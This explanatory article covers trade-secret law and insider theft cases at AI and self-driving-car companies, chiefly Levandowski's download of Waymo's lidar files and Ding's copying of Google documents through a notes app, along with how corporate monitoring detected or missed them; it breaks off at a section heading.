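# Trade-secret theft at AI and self-driving-car companies: methods, skill and detection

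## What trade-secret theft is, and how companies watch their files

Trade-secret theft is the taking of confidential business information by someone with no right to it. In the United States it is a federal crime, and the owner can also sue. At companies that build AI models or self-driving cars, most of this information is in files that engineers open every day. An *insider*, someone who takes material using access the company gave them for their job, does not need to break in. The accused in each of the three best-known cases was an engineer at the company: Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving-car project and later joined Uber; Linwei Ding, who worked on software for Google's data centers; and Xuechen Li of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

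### What counts as a trade secret

Almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets certain conditions. Congress's definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), includes formulas, prototypes and program code, in whatever form the owner keeps them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, publishes model instructions for trial judges to read to juries. One of these, *23.16 Trade Secret*, lists three conditions. The information must actually be secret, meaning that others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. And the information must have economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

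"Reasonable" protection can be far from perfect. Prosecutors have to show that the company made a real effort to protect the secret, but they don't have to prove that it never got out anywhere. The company's locks, logins and confidentiality agreements therefore become evidence at trial, and the defense can attack them.

Under the same instruction, people are free to change jobs. The skills an employee develops at work are not trade secrets, but particular facts learned there can be, even if the employee takes them only in memory. A novel combination of public facts can also be a trade secret. The law does not protect against a rival who takes a product apart to see how it works or who arrives at the same idea independently.

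### The two crimes and the civil claim

The broader of the two criminal charges is theft of trade secrets. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. They must also prove that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and that the defendant knowingly committed one of more than two dozen forbidden acts, including copying, photographing, downloading, uploading, sending and possessing.

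Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the secret or made money from it, because the intent is enough. The crime includes copying or sending "without authorization", so an engineer who is allowed to open a document at work can still commit the crime by uploading it to a private account.

*Economic espionage*, § 1831, covers the same acts when the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* defines a foreign instrumentality as an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A private company does not qualify merely by being in China. Prosecutors have less to prove in other respects, since they need not show injury to the owner or an economic benefit.

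It is less clear how closely the foreign government must be involved in the theft. Federal judge Vince Chhabria held that the government need not have sponsored the theft and that the thief need not have disclosed the secret, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He also read "benefit" to include reputational, strategic and tactical gains. The comment on the model instruction, quoting earlier appeals decisions, recommends using the instruction where there is evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", which does not fit easily with his reading.

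A defendant can be convicted of attempt or conspiracy under either section even if the information was not a trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was.

*Misappropriation*, the civil wrong, means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let owners sue over it in federal court (U.S. Code, *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*). The owner can sue the engineer, and also the new employer if it used the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that it came from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. A judge can issue an injunction, but it can't keep a person out of a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property without first hearing the other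 side. The owner has three years to sue from the day it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. State trade-secret laws still apply alongside the federal act.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Civil misappropriation (§ 1836) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | Usually the owner |
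| Intended benefit | Economic, to anyone but the owner | Of any kind, to a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | None required |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | No prison; damages, plus up to twice that sum on top if the act was willful and malicious |
| Maximum fine for an organization | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | No fine; damages as for a person |
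| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More probably true than not |

Most of the criminal maximums come from the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* and from § 1832. Section 1832 gives no dollar figure for an individual's fine, so the $250,000 figure comes from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The sentencing judge must also order the defendant to compensate the victim, and the government may confiscate property that came from the crime or was used to commit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. The civil standard of proof, given in the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, is much easier to meet than the criminal one, so a company can win its lawsuit on evidence that would not support a conviction.

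### How much each court document can bear

Much of what the public knows about these thefts comes from court papers, which vary widely in how thoroughly their claims have been tested. A complaint is one side's account. The company's lawyers write it in a civil suit, while in a criminal case a federal agent usually swears to it to persuade a judge there is probable cause to believe the accused committed a crime. It may rest on excellent evidence, such as a server log, but the accused has not yet had a chance to answer.

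An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who normally hear only the prosecution's evidence and decide whether it justifies charges. Trial judges tell jurors that an indictment "is not evidence and does not prove anything", in the wording of the Ninth Circuit's *1.2 The Charge*. Charges can also stay pending for years and end without a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage prosecution of Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The department dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same charges again.

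A guilty plea carries far more weight, because the defendant admits the crime in open court and the judge must find a factual basis for it. But defendants often plead guilty as part of a bargain, and the plea establishes nothing about the counts that prosecutors drop in return or about allegations the defendant did not admit.

A guilty verdict in a federal criminal trial means all the jurors agreed that prosecutors had proved every element of the crime. Jurors normally give one answer per count without reasons, so a verdict leaves many details from the trial unresolved, such as the exact number of files or what first gave the defendant the idea. A civil verdict requires a lower standard of proof, and many civil suits settle before a jury reaches a verdict.

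Courts can also overturn verdicts over legal errors that have little to do with who took what. *A $40 Million Jury Instruction Error Sends Trade Secret Dispute Back* (National Law Review, 2026) covers a suit by Comet Technologies, a maker of X-ray and radio-frequency products, against a competitor. The Ninth Circuit reversed the jury's damages award because the trial judge had misinformed jurors about which side had to prove whether outsiders could readily have discovered the secrets by proper means.

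After a conviction, the defendant can ask the trial judge for an acquittal or a new trial. A judge considering acquittal views the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution, without reassessing which witnesses to believe, and asks whether any rational juror could have convicted on it. The judge can therefore find the evidence sufficient and refuse to acquit without personally agreeing with the verdict. A judge who grants an acquittal has found too little proof of some element of the charge, but convictions on other charges may survive.

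In June 2026, Judge Chhabria let Ding's convictions for theft of trade secrets stand, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he threw out Ding's convictions for economic espionage. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him as writing that this was "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without sufficient evidence of one element of the crime.

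Such rulings are not final either. Prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, and Ding is appealing his remaining convictions.

### What the companies guard

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers turn into working software. At an AI company it includes the programs that train and run the models, and at a self-driving-car company it includes the programs that interpret sensor data and steer the car.

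Hardware designs matter just as much to some of these companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) in the Ding case describes at length Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, which are chips that Google designs for AI work. Google links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and software called the cluster management system assigns tasks to the chips. Prosecutors called that system the "brain" of the data centers. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's chips. For self-driving cars, the corresponding hardware is often lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of the road. The secrets are in the circuit boards and the arrangement of lasers and lenses.

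Training methods for an AI model cover which data to use, in what proportions and with what settings, and which promising ideas failed. A method can be short enough to remember, which makes it hard to tell a company's secret from a researcher's own skill. Model weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model works. Someone who copies the weights and has suitable software and hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

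### What the companies record

A company's computers record ordinary work even when no one is under suspicion. A file server, the central machine where engineers store shared work, typically logs which account opened or downloaded which file, and when. *Data loss prevention* software records or blocks transfers of company files to outside destinations, such as a personal cloud account or a USB drive.

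Other records tie this activity to a person. Login records connect an account to a particular laptop and to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and indicates its approximate location. Two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, also leaves a record. Door readers record when and where someone used a badge, and cameras can show who was holding it.

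The same record can provide the *trigger*, the first event that makes the company or investigators suspect a particular person, or it can go unread for months and then be used for *reconstruction*, working out afterwards what was taken and when. The *detection lag* is the number of days between the first known taking and the trigger. It may be long even at a company with excellent logs, because a person or program has to notice the relevant entry.

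The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Ding describes such a system at Google. Prosecutors alleged that Google had guards across its campus and cameras on most entry points. Employees had to badge in at the front entrances, and only some badges opened certain floors and areas. Guests had to register in advance and stay with an escort.

Google used a data loss prevention system to monitor and log certain data transfers into and out of its network. It identified and authenticated every device before it could connect, required two-factor authentication for work accounts, and logged employees' activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also limited access to certain sensitive information on the network to employees whose duties related to it.

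Google also gathered badge times and locations, IP addresses and two-factor logs in one database, which automated tools and human analysts regularly checked for signs of malicious activity. If someone used an employee's account in one place while that employee's badge opened a door in another, the system sent the security team an alert, named in the later indictment as the "Impossible Location Signal". Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access for those traveling to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran.

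These are all allegations, and prosecutors had a reason to include them, since they needed to prove that Google had taken reasonable measures. They described a system that "monitored and logged" certain transfers, but did not allege that it blocked them. Limiting files to the people who need them keeps out curious colleagues, but an insider whose job requires the files still has access.

### The five stages of a theft

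An insider's theft can have up to five stages, though they may overlap and some may never happen. The first is *access*, which is how the person was able to open the material. Insiders usually have access through their job duties or account permissions. The second is *gathering*, which means finding the files and copying them, for example by downloading them from a server to a work laptop. At this point the material may still be on the company's own equipment, and the copying may look much like normal work.

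*Removal*, technically called *exfiltration*, means moving material from a company's systems or premises to a place the company does not control, such as a private cloud account, a personal device or a sheet of paper in a bag.

*Concealment* is anything the person did to hide the taking, before or after it, such as disguising a file or lying to an investigator. Prosecutors can prove trade-secret theft without it, but they have good reason to look for it, because a person who hides a transfer probably knew that the company would object.

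The last stage is *use*, such as showing the material to a new employer, building a product from it or using it to raise money. The crime does not require use, but in a civil case use can determine how much the defendant owes. This is often the hardest stage for the victim to document, because the company's logs cover only its own network and the evidence is on someone else's computers.

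## Downloading a design server: Anthony Levandowski, Google and Uber

Anthony Levandowski joined Google as an engineer in 2007 and was a founding member of Project Chauffeur, the self-driving-car program that Google began in 2009. He resigned without notice in January 2016 to run his own self-driving company, Ottomotto (Otto), which Uber bought that August. In December 2016 Project Chauffeur became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Two months later Waymo sued Uber and Otto for misappropriation. Levandowski was not a defendant in that suit, but in 2019 a federal grand jury indicted him for theft of trade secrets.

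Judge William Alsup presided over both cases. He set out the main facts in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc., et al* (2017), his May 2017 ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on Waymo's request for limits on Uber until the trial. He described most of these facts only as likely to be proven at trial, and the suit settled before a jury could decide on them. The firmest evidence is what Levandowski admitted when he pleaded guilty in 2020. He gave some detail about taking the files but very little about what happened to them afterward.

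### Access

Project Chauffeur's engineers kept their hardware designs, such as circuit-board drawings, on a server that ran Subversion, or SVN, a program that stores files and records every change to them. They kept presentations and spreadsheets on Google Drive. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's indictment, *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019), an employee who wanted to use the SVN server had to email its administrator for a username and password. Alsup found that the server encrypted its traffic and admitted only people on a list that Google regularly audited.

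Levandowski headed the lidar engineering team by the time he left, and he used his own login to get into both places. He had signed three employment agreements, in 2007, 2009 and 2012, that required him to keep Google's information confidential.

### The download

On December 3, 2015, Levandowski used his work laptop to search Google's internal website for instructions on logging in to the SVN server. On December 11 he downloaded more than 14,000 files from it. Waymo (2017) alleged in its complaint that the files totaled 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes related to lidar, and contained specifications for each version of every generation of its lidar circuit boards.

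Prosecutors later wrote that this was the only day he used the server. In the *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2020), the U.S. Attorney's Office cited trial testimony that he had asked for a login and downloaded the necessary software about a week earlier. Alsup's order, written before that testimony, puts the installation on December 11 itself.

An SVN server holds the master copy of a project, and each engineer works on their own copy. To get one, the engineer uses a client program, in this case TortoiseSVN, to do a "checkout", which copies the chosen folder, normally with everything inside it, onto the engineer's computer. The engineer edits the files and sends the changes back to the server, which records them as a new version. Later updates download only what colleagues have changed since, so the first checkout usually transfers far more data than any update.

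Uber relied on this to defend the download. At a hearing in September 2017, its lawyer, Arturo Gonzalez, argued that the system copies the documents automatically when an employee first opens it, and that there could be "an innocent explanation" (Kendall 2017, *Hearing offers peek at what Uber stands to lose in Waymo trial*). Alsup doubted that the man in charge would not know how to use the system, and asked why Levandowski had not come to court to say so himself. Levandowski had instead invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself more than 400 times in a single day of questioning, according to *Waymo vs. Uber* (Harris). Uber's lawyers repeated the argument at trial in February 2018, calling the downloads automatic and meaningless (Bayles 2018, *Smoking Gun Or Red Herring*).

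The argument explains the number of files well. A manager who wanted a handful of drawings could have ended up with all 14,000 files, and prosecutors themselves wrote that he had taken the whole repository "indiscriminately". It doesn't explain why he first set up access to the server while he was negotiating with Uber and about to resign. It also doesn't explain how the files reached his personal laptop three days later, since a checkout on a work laptop puts files only on that laptop.

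### What Google's engineers made of it

Sasha Zbrozek, the hardware engineer who designed the server, had no suspicions when lawyers first asked him about the download. In an email exchange on October 5, 2016, an outside lawyer said it was a little strange that Levandowski had used the server only once. Zbrozek replied that a high-level manager might well look in once, perhaps to check on a part's progress, and that it "doesn't ring the alarm bells for me". He added that the data was "low-value enough" that the company had considered hosting it off its own servers. *Alarm didn't ring at Waymo before Uber was sued for theft* (Rosenblatt and Bergen, 2017) reported the emails after the court unsealed them. In a later message, which Courthouse News quoted from the trial, Zbrozek complained that the investigation was having a chilling effect on hardware engineers, because "we all do full checkouts".

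Uber used the emails to argue that Waymo had not protected the files well enough for them to count as trade secrets. Waymo answered that Uber was "trying to make something out of nothing". Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Rosenblatt and Bergen that he doubted the emails would defeat Waymo's case.

On the witness stand, Zbrozek took back much of what he had written about value. He testified that the server held all the electronics needed for a self-driving car and that "clearly there's a lot of value there". He said he had meant that Google treated hardware as a "second-class citizen" compared with software, according to Jeong's *I'm not so sure Waymo's going to win against Uber*. He also said he didn't know what a trade secret was. To explain the change, Uber's lawyers brought out that a Waymo lawyer had told Zbrozek, the day before Waymo sued, that Google wanted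 him to say everything on the server was confidential.

Zbrozek's first opinion is more candid, since he gave it before there was a lawsuit to win. But the legal test is whether the information has economic value because it is secret, and an engineer's offhand ranking of hardware below software does not settle that. Pierre-Yves Droz, who helped develop Waymo's lidar, gave the jury more concrete evidence. He testified that Waymo's unit cost about $4,000 and worked at long range, while a commercial lidar from the supplier Velodyne cost $75,000 and worked at medium range. He also admitted that he had once taken an old Waymo lidar home and used it in an art installation at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, which weakened Waymo's claim that it guarded its secrets.

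Zbrozek was a better witness on whether the download looked suspicious, because he knew how engineers used the server. A full checkout by someone with a valid login looked ordinary to him. Gonzalez suggested that he did not know whether anyone monitored logins or checkouts. Zbrozek agreed, comparing them to trips to the fridge for water, which he said nobody monitors either.

### Removal to a personal laptop

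On December 14 Levandowski attached a removable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours. Alsup called it a "portable data transfer device". Waymo's complaint identified it as an SD card, the kind of small memory card used in cameras, and Waymo's lawyers later mentioned a card reader. The company's public statement, *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017), described it as an external drive.

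When Waymo sued, it could show that Levandowski had attached the device but not where the files had gone. That information was in a report that Uber and Otto had commissioned before the sale from Stroz Friedberg, a digital-forensics firm. *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) describes system logs from Levandowski's MacBook that listed some 24,000 files on December 14 in a desktop folder named "chauffeur-svn". The firm's timeline counts files and folders together, which may explain part of the gap between 24,000 and 14,000. Uber fought to keep the report private until an appeals court ordered its release in September 2017. According to Kendall, Waymo's lawyers then said they could place all but seven of the 14,000 files on the personal laptop.

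Levandowski acknowledged the download and the transfer in his plea agreement, which the U.S. Attorney's Office summarized in *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*.

He also admitted downloading at least 20 files from Google Drive directly to his personal laptop between October 2015 and January 2016. The indictment lists seven of them: a presentation on a laser design from November 19, another on a lidar engineering problem from December 18, four sets of calibration, tuning and testing instructions from January 4, and a status document from January 11 titled "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015".

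Prosecutors also said that on December 21 he uploaded Project Chauffeur lidar files to his personal Dropbox account. Stroz Friedberg's timeline for that day lists only a source-code example and a test report for the HDL-64E, a lidar that Velodyne sold commercially. If these are the same upload, some of the material may have been less sensitive than the prosecutors' description suggests.

At the civil trial, Andy Crain, a forensic expert for Waymo, testified that Levandowski had gathered the SVN files into a single package on his laptop and that two copies had gone onto other devices, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say*. One copy went to a Drobo, a box that holds several hard disks. Stroz Friedberg had noted that Levandowski seemed to use the Drobo to back up his laptop, so that copy could have come from a routine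 backup. The second went to a device that nobody identified. Levandowski had also connected a drive named "NEWCO", the code name that he and Uber used for his future company. Crain could neither prove nor rule out that the files were on it, because no investigator ever found the drive.

### Concealment

On December 18, four days after the transfer, Levandowski wiped his work laptop by installing a new operating system. Waymo alleged that he did this to destroy evidence of what had happened to the files, and that he then used the laptop for only a few more minutes. In his 2017 order, Alsup considered the wiping likely to be proven at trial.

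The reason for the deletions on his own devices is less clear. System logs showed the SVN folder in the MacBook's Trash on December 14, the day it arrived. Waymo's lawyer Charles Verhoeven told the court that this showed "guilty knowledge". Stroz Friedberg thought it could have been a good-faith effort to clear Google's material off the laptop before leaving. Crain's testimony about the two outside copies makes good faith less likely, though it is weaker evidence if the Drobo copy was an automatic backup.

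The innocent explanation becomes less plausible over time. On February 9, 2016, about two weeks after Levandowski resigned, some 20,000 items on his laptop were moved to the Trash. On March 1 he texted someone about a "good reminder to delete the iMessages every night", and on March 9 he told Lior Ron, a colleague at Otto, to delete all the messages on his computer and phone. On March 22, at Stroz Friedberg's office for his interview, he tried to empty the Trash on his laptop, but examiners found that it was already empty. The firm acknowledged that many of the deletions might have been attempts to comply with his duties to Google. But it wrote that by March he knew investigators were about to preserve his devices and should have left the job to them.

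### How Google found out

Levandowski's outside businesses had worried Google for years. Waymo's lawyers said at his deposition that one of its suppliers had called in 2013 to report that a small company, Odin Wave, had ordered parts resembling Google's. Prosecutors later alleged that Levandowski had helped form Odin Wave, a lidar company, without telling Google.

A run of abrupt resignations by employees leaving for Otto triggered the 2016 investigation. In July, John Krafcik, who ran the self-driving project, emailed the head of human resources that two more people had gone to Otto and that he needed a plan. Over the summer, Google began to look into how the employees had left. July was about nine months after Levandowski's first known Drive downloads and seven months after the SVN download.

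Around October, Gary Brown, a forensics engineer at Google, discovered Levandowski's downloads and smaller ones by two other employees who had left for Otto: Sameer Kshirsagar, a manager who negotiated with lidar suppliers, and Radu Raduta, a manufacturing engineer. By October 5, Google's lawyers knew of the single visit to the SVN server and were discussing it with Zbrozek. Kshirsagar's case shows the limits of log entries as evidence. He had exported five documents from Google Drive about a month before leaving, but he later swore that he had done so for his work and had kept no copies.

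The best-known piece of evidence came later, on December 13, 2016. An employee of Gorilla Circuits, which made circuit boards for Waymo's lidar, sent an email with the subject line "OTTO FILES" to a list of people working on Uber's order. The list mistakenly included a Waymo engineer, William Grossman. The attached drawings showed a circuit board that looked to him very much like one of Waymo's. He showed them to his manager, and everyone they consulted higher up agreed. Google's investigators had already found the download two months earlier, but the email gave Waymo its first evidence that Uber might be using the designs.

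Waymo then looked for confirmation in public records. On February 3, 2017, it asked Nevada officials for documents about Otto, and six days later received a filing in which Otto described an "in-house custom built 64-laser" lidar. Waymo sued on February 23. In March, Uber wrote to the Nevada authorities that vehicles tested and certified there had used only commercially available lidar. In court, however, it did not contest Waymo's claim that the filing referred to an in-house project called Spider.

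The email mattered much less at trial than it had in the complaint. The drawings related to an alleged trade secret that was no longer in the case, and Alsup told Waymo's lawyers, out of the jury's hearing, that the email had "nothing to do with any trade secret that's in play".

### What Uber knew before it bought Otto

Levandowski had been talking to Uber since about May 2015. By December, while he still worked at Google, they were negotiating the sale of the company he would leave to run, and in January they discussed payments that depended on meeting lidar targets. In March 2016 Uber and Otto, through their law firms, hired Stroz Friedberg to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept Google's confidential information. Stroz Friedberg collected 53 devices and online accounts from the five.

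Levandowski told Uber about some of the material himself. At a meeting on March 11, he said he had found five disks in a closet at home containing Google source code, design files and engineering documents. He later told Stroz Friedberg that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, had wanted nothing to do with the disks and had told him to "do what he needed to do", while another Uber executive had instructed him to preserve them. Ron recalled that Kalanick did not care what happened to the disks as long as they did not end up at Uber. Uber said in a court filing that Kalanick had "emphatically" refused any such information, according to Fortune's *Uber Says It Never Told Levandowski to Take Waymo's Files* (2017).

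Levandowski said he then took the disks to a commercial shredder in Oakland and watched them being destroyed. Stroz Friedberg's investigators could not confirm this. None of the staff they asked recognized his picture, and the only matching receipt, a cash payment for five disks, was dated three days after the meeting and had an illegible signature.

Levandowski's disks probably held newer material than he had described. He said he had last used the information on them between November 2014 and January 2015, as part of his normal work. But Stroz Friedberg's records show that the Drobo that held the disks was connected to his laptop as late as March 8, 2016, though possibly only for a backup. Crain later testified that the December 2015 files had been copied to the Drobo.

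Levandowski had told the investigators that he did not sync his Google mail to the laptop, but they found about 50,000 of his work emails on it, saved in September 2014. The investigators wrote that it was hard to believe he had not known how much he had kept. They also identified about 347 other files containing proprietary information about the self-driving project, last opened between September 2015 and March 2016. He had opened the weekly status document on February 24, four weeks after he resigned.

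Uber's outside lawyers saw interview notes and file-access reports in April 2016, before Uber signed the purchase agreement. The finished report is dated August 5, and the deal closed that month. Alsup put the price at about $680 million. One of Uber's lawyers told the court in 2017 that the company's in-house lawyers had seen the 33-page summary but not its exhibits, according to Courthouse News' *Uber Says It Knew About Theft of Waymo Secrets*. The directors seem to have known less. Bill Gurley, a director when the board approved the purchase, testified that he had not read the report and had heard it had "come back clean".

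Alsup concluded in May 2017 that Uber "likely knew or at least should have known" that Levandowski had kept Waymo's files. He did so without the Stroz Friedberg report, which Uber was still withholding and which makes the conclusion much stronger. Levandowski told Uber's chief executive on March 11 that he had some of Google's files. It is far less clear that anyone at Uber ever received them.

### Whether Uber used the files

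Stroz Friedberg wrote that it had "discovered no evidence" that Levandowski transferred Google's data to Otto or anyone else. That finding depends on how thorough its search was. The firm reported checking the removable drives it received against the computers' connection records to make sure it had them all. But Melanie Maugeri, who managed its digital forensics work in 2016, testified that she had examined only equipment that Levandowski handed over. No one had told her to look for transfers to external drives, and she would not have had time to do so on that schedule. No one had asked her to inspect the computers at Otto's offices either. The firm also found 734 source-code files from Levandowski's devices and accounts and could not tell whether they were Google's.

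Uber said that searches of its servers had turned up none of the 14,000 files and that it had developed its lidar independently. Alsup was not impressed in 2017, noting that Uber's account of its lidar work left Levandowski out altogether, although Uber had paid heavily for him and put him in charge of its self-driving program. Uber had also found no document of a policy to keep him away from lidar design. Levandowski could have consulted the files on his own devices without putting them on Uber's servers.

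Uber, which had fired Levandowski by then, offered another motive for the downloads in a June 2017 filing. It said he had taken the files to make sure he received a $120 million bonus from Waymo, but it did not explain how having them would help.

Waymo's case also had weaknesses. It claimed 121 trade secrets when it asked for the injunction, but Alsup found that not all of them qualified and that Waymo had traced few into Uber's technology. He granted limited restrictions and rejected Waymo's patent claims at that stage. By September 2017, Waymo was nevertheless seeking $2.6 billion for one secret. Eight secrets remained when the trial opened in February 2018. The jury heard four days of testimony. The two sides settled on February 9, according to Courthouse News' *Former Waymo Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Company Trade Secrets*.

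In the settlement, Uber gave Alphabet some of its own stock and revised its software, according to *Levandowski, former Uber self-driving head, agrees to plea deal over Google secrets* (2020). The Verge valued the settlement at more than $244 million. No judge or jury made a final finding that Uber had used a Waymo trade secret.

### The charges and the plea

The August 2019 indictment charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, one for each file. Twenty-six of the files came from the SVN server and seven from Google Drive. Prosecutors expected the main dispute to be over whether each file was a trade secret, and Zbrozek's emails would have given the defense some support.

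That fight never took place, because in March 2020 Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to count 33, which concerned the weekly status document. This 61-page spreadsheet listed quarterly goals for Project Chauffeur's teams and technical problems that its engineers had solved. He admitted that it was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, and that he had opened it after leaving Google. In return, prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts.

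| | SVN design server | Google Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Files he admitted downloading | About 14,000 | At least 20 |
| Files named in the charges | 26 | 7 |
| Files he admitted were trade secrets | None | 1 |

He therefore admitted taking the 14,000 files but not that any of them was a trade secret, and he was not convicted of stealing 14,000 trade secrets. He also admitted that he meant to use the Google Drive files for his own benefit, but prosecutors reported no such admission about the SVN files.

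The spreadsheet may also have been the easiest file to connect with his negotiations. He downloaded it on January 11, 2016, while he and Uber were bargaining over lidar targets, and last opened it two days after they signed draft terms. Prosecutors wrote that it was "not difficult to imagine" him consulting it as he negotiated. The dates make that a reasonable inference, but prosecutors offered no record of him using its contents in the talks.

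The two sides agreed that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. That figure is the top of a loss band in the federal sentencing guidelines, $550,000 to $1.5 million, not an appraisal of the technology. The band, combined with credit for accepting responsibility, led to a recommended sentence of 24 to 30 months.

Levandowski wanted the presentence report limited to the facts in his plea agreement, because the government had not proved the rest at trial. Prosecutors replied that a judge may consider a defendant's wider conduct at sentencing, under a lower standard of proof than a conviction requires. They asked for 27 months in prison. At the hearing on August 4, 2020, Levandowski pleaded for mercy, according to Rosenblatt's (2020) *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*.

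Judge Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, calling his offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", as quoted in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He also imposed a $95,000 fine and three years of supervised release, and ordered Levandowski to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution. The restitution covered what Waymo and Google had spent helping the government's investigation, not the value of anything Levandowski took.

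Alsup let him delay the start of his prison sentence because of the COVID-19 pandemic. He never served it, because President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term.

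## Copying documents through a notes app: Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied the contents of internal documents piece by piece for almost a year, while he looked for work in China and then planned a company there. Levandowski, by contrast, copied a whole design server in one day. Google discovered Ding's copying in the last days of 2023, after he had resigned. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria later acquitted him of espionage but let the theft convictions stand.

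Levandowski's guilty plea left most of the evidence against him untested at trial. Ding pleaded not guilty, so Google's investigators had to testify before a jury. His lawyers did not deny the copying. "Yes, Linwei took notes. Yes, he started a business in China," one of them, Lora Krsulich, told the jurors, according to The Wire China, an online magazine that covers China's economy. The defense disputed whether the notes contained trade secrets and what Ding meant to do with them.

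### Access

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop the software that runs its AI data centers. He worked partly on software for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Google buys from another company and uses alongside its own TPUs. His job allowed him to read confidential documents about the chips, the software and the AI models that ran on them. He found the documents he copied on Moma, Google's internal website.

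In the superseding indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Google limited access to the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The defense said at trial that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). These descriptions are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same documents. Either way, Ding did not have to get around any barrier to read them.

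Ding had signed an employment agreement that barred him from using confidential information for anyone but Google and from keeping copies after he left. It also barred outside work directly related to Google's business.

### Notes, PDFs and a private account

According to the indictment, Ding copied material from Google's documents into Apple Notes, the note-taking app on his work MacBook. He then converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. He made his first upload on May 21, 2022, and his last on May 2, 2023.

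The Wire China reported that Ding pasted both text and screenshots into the notes. He converted and uploaded 129 notes on the first day and had uploaded nearly 600 by the end of July, including 55 that prosecutors later called trade secrets. He uploaded a second group in 2023, around the time he was planning a new company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

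According to the indictment, Ding sent the files to a cloud account and did not download them to his own computer until December 2023. Some news reports instead describe his personal computer as the destination. The difference later became important to the espionage charges.

The notes app made the copies harder for Google's software to recognize. Matt Linton, a member of the Google security team that investigated Ding, testified that a monitoring tool called WebProtect relied partly on information attached to a document, such as identifiers for its authors or the internal folder it came from. Ding's pasted copies lacked that information.

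It is less clear whether he chose the app for this reason. Prosecutors wrote in both indictments that the method "helped DING evade immediate detection", which describes its effect, not his motive. At trial they went further and said he had bypassed Google's monitoring. But Ding had used the app since his first day at Google for all kinds of notes, including a summary of a self-help book and advice to himself about communicating with colleagues. His note-taking may have started as a habit that he only later used to take documents. Turning hundreds of notes into PDFs and sending them to a private account is harder to explain as note-taking, and Chhabria later described him as having "surreptitiously uploaded" the secrets.

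The method also seems to have hurt him in court. Miller (2026) reported in *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken* that jurors said after the trial they had based their verdict on the kind of information he took and how he took it.

### How much he took

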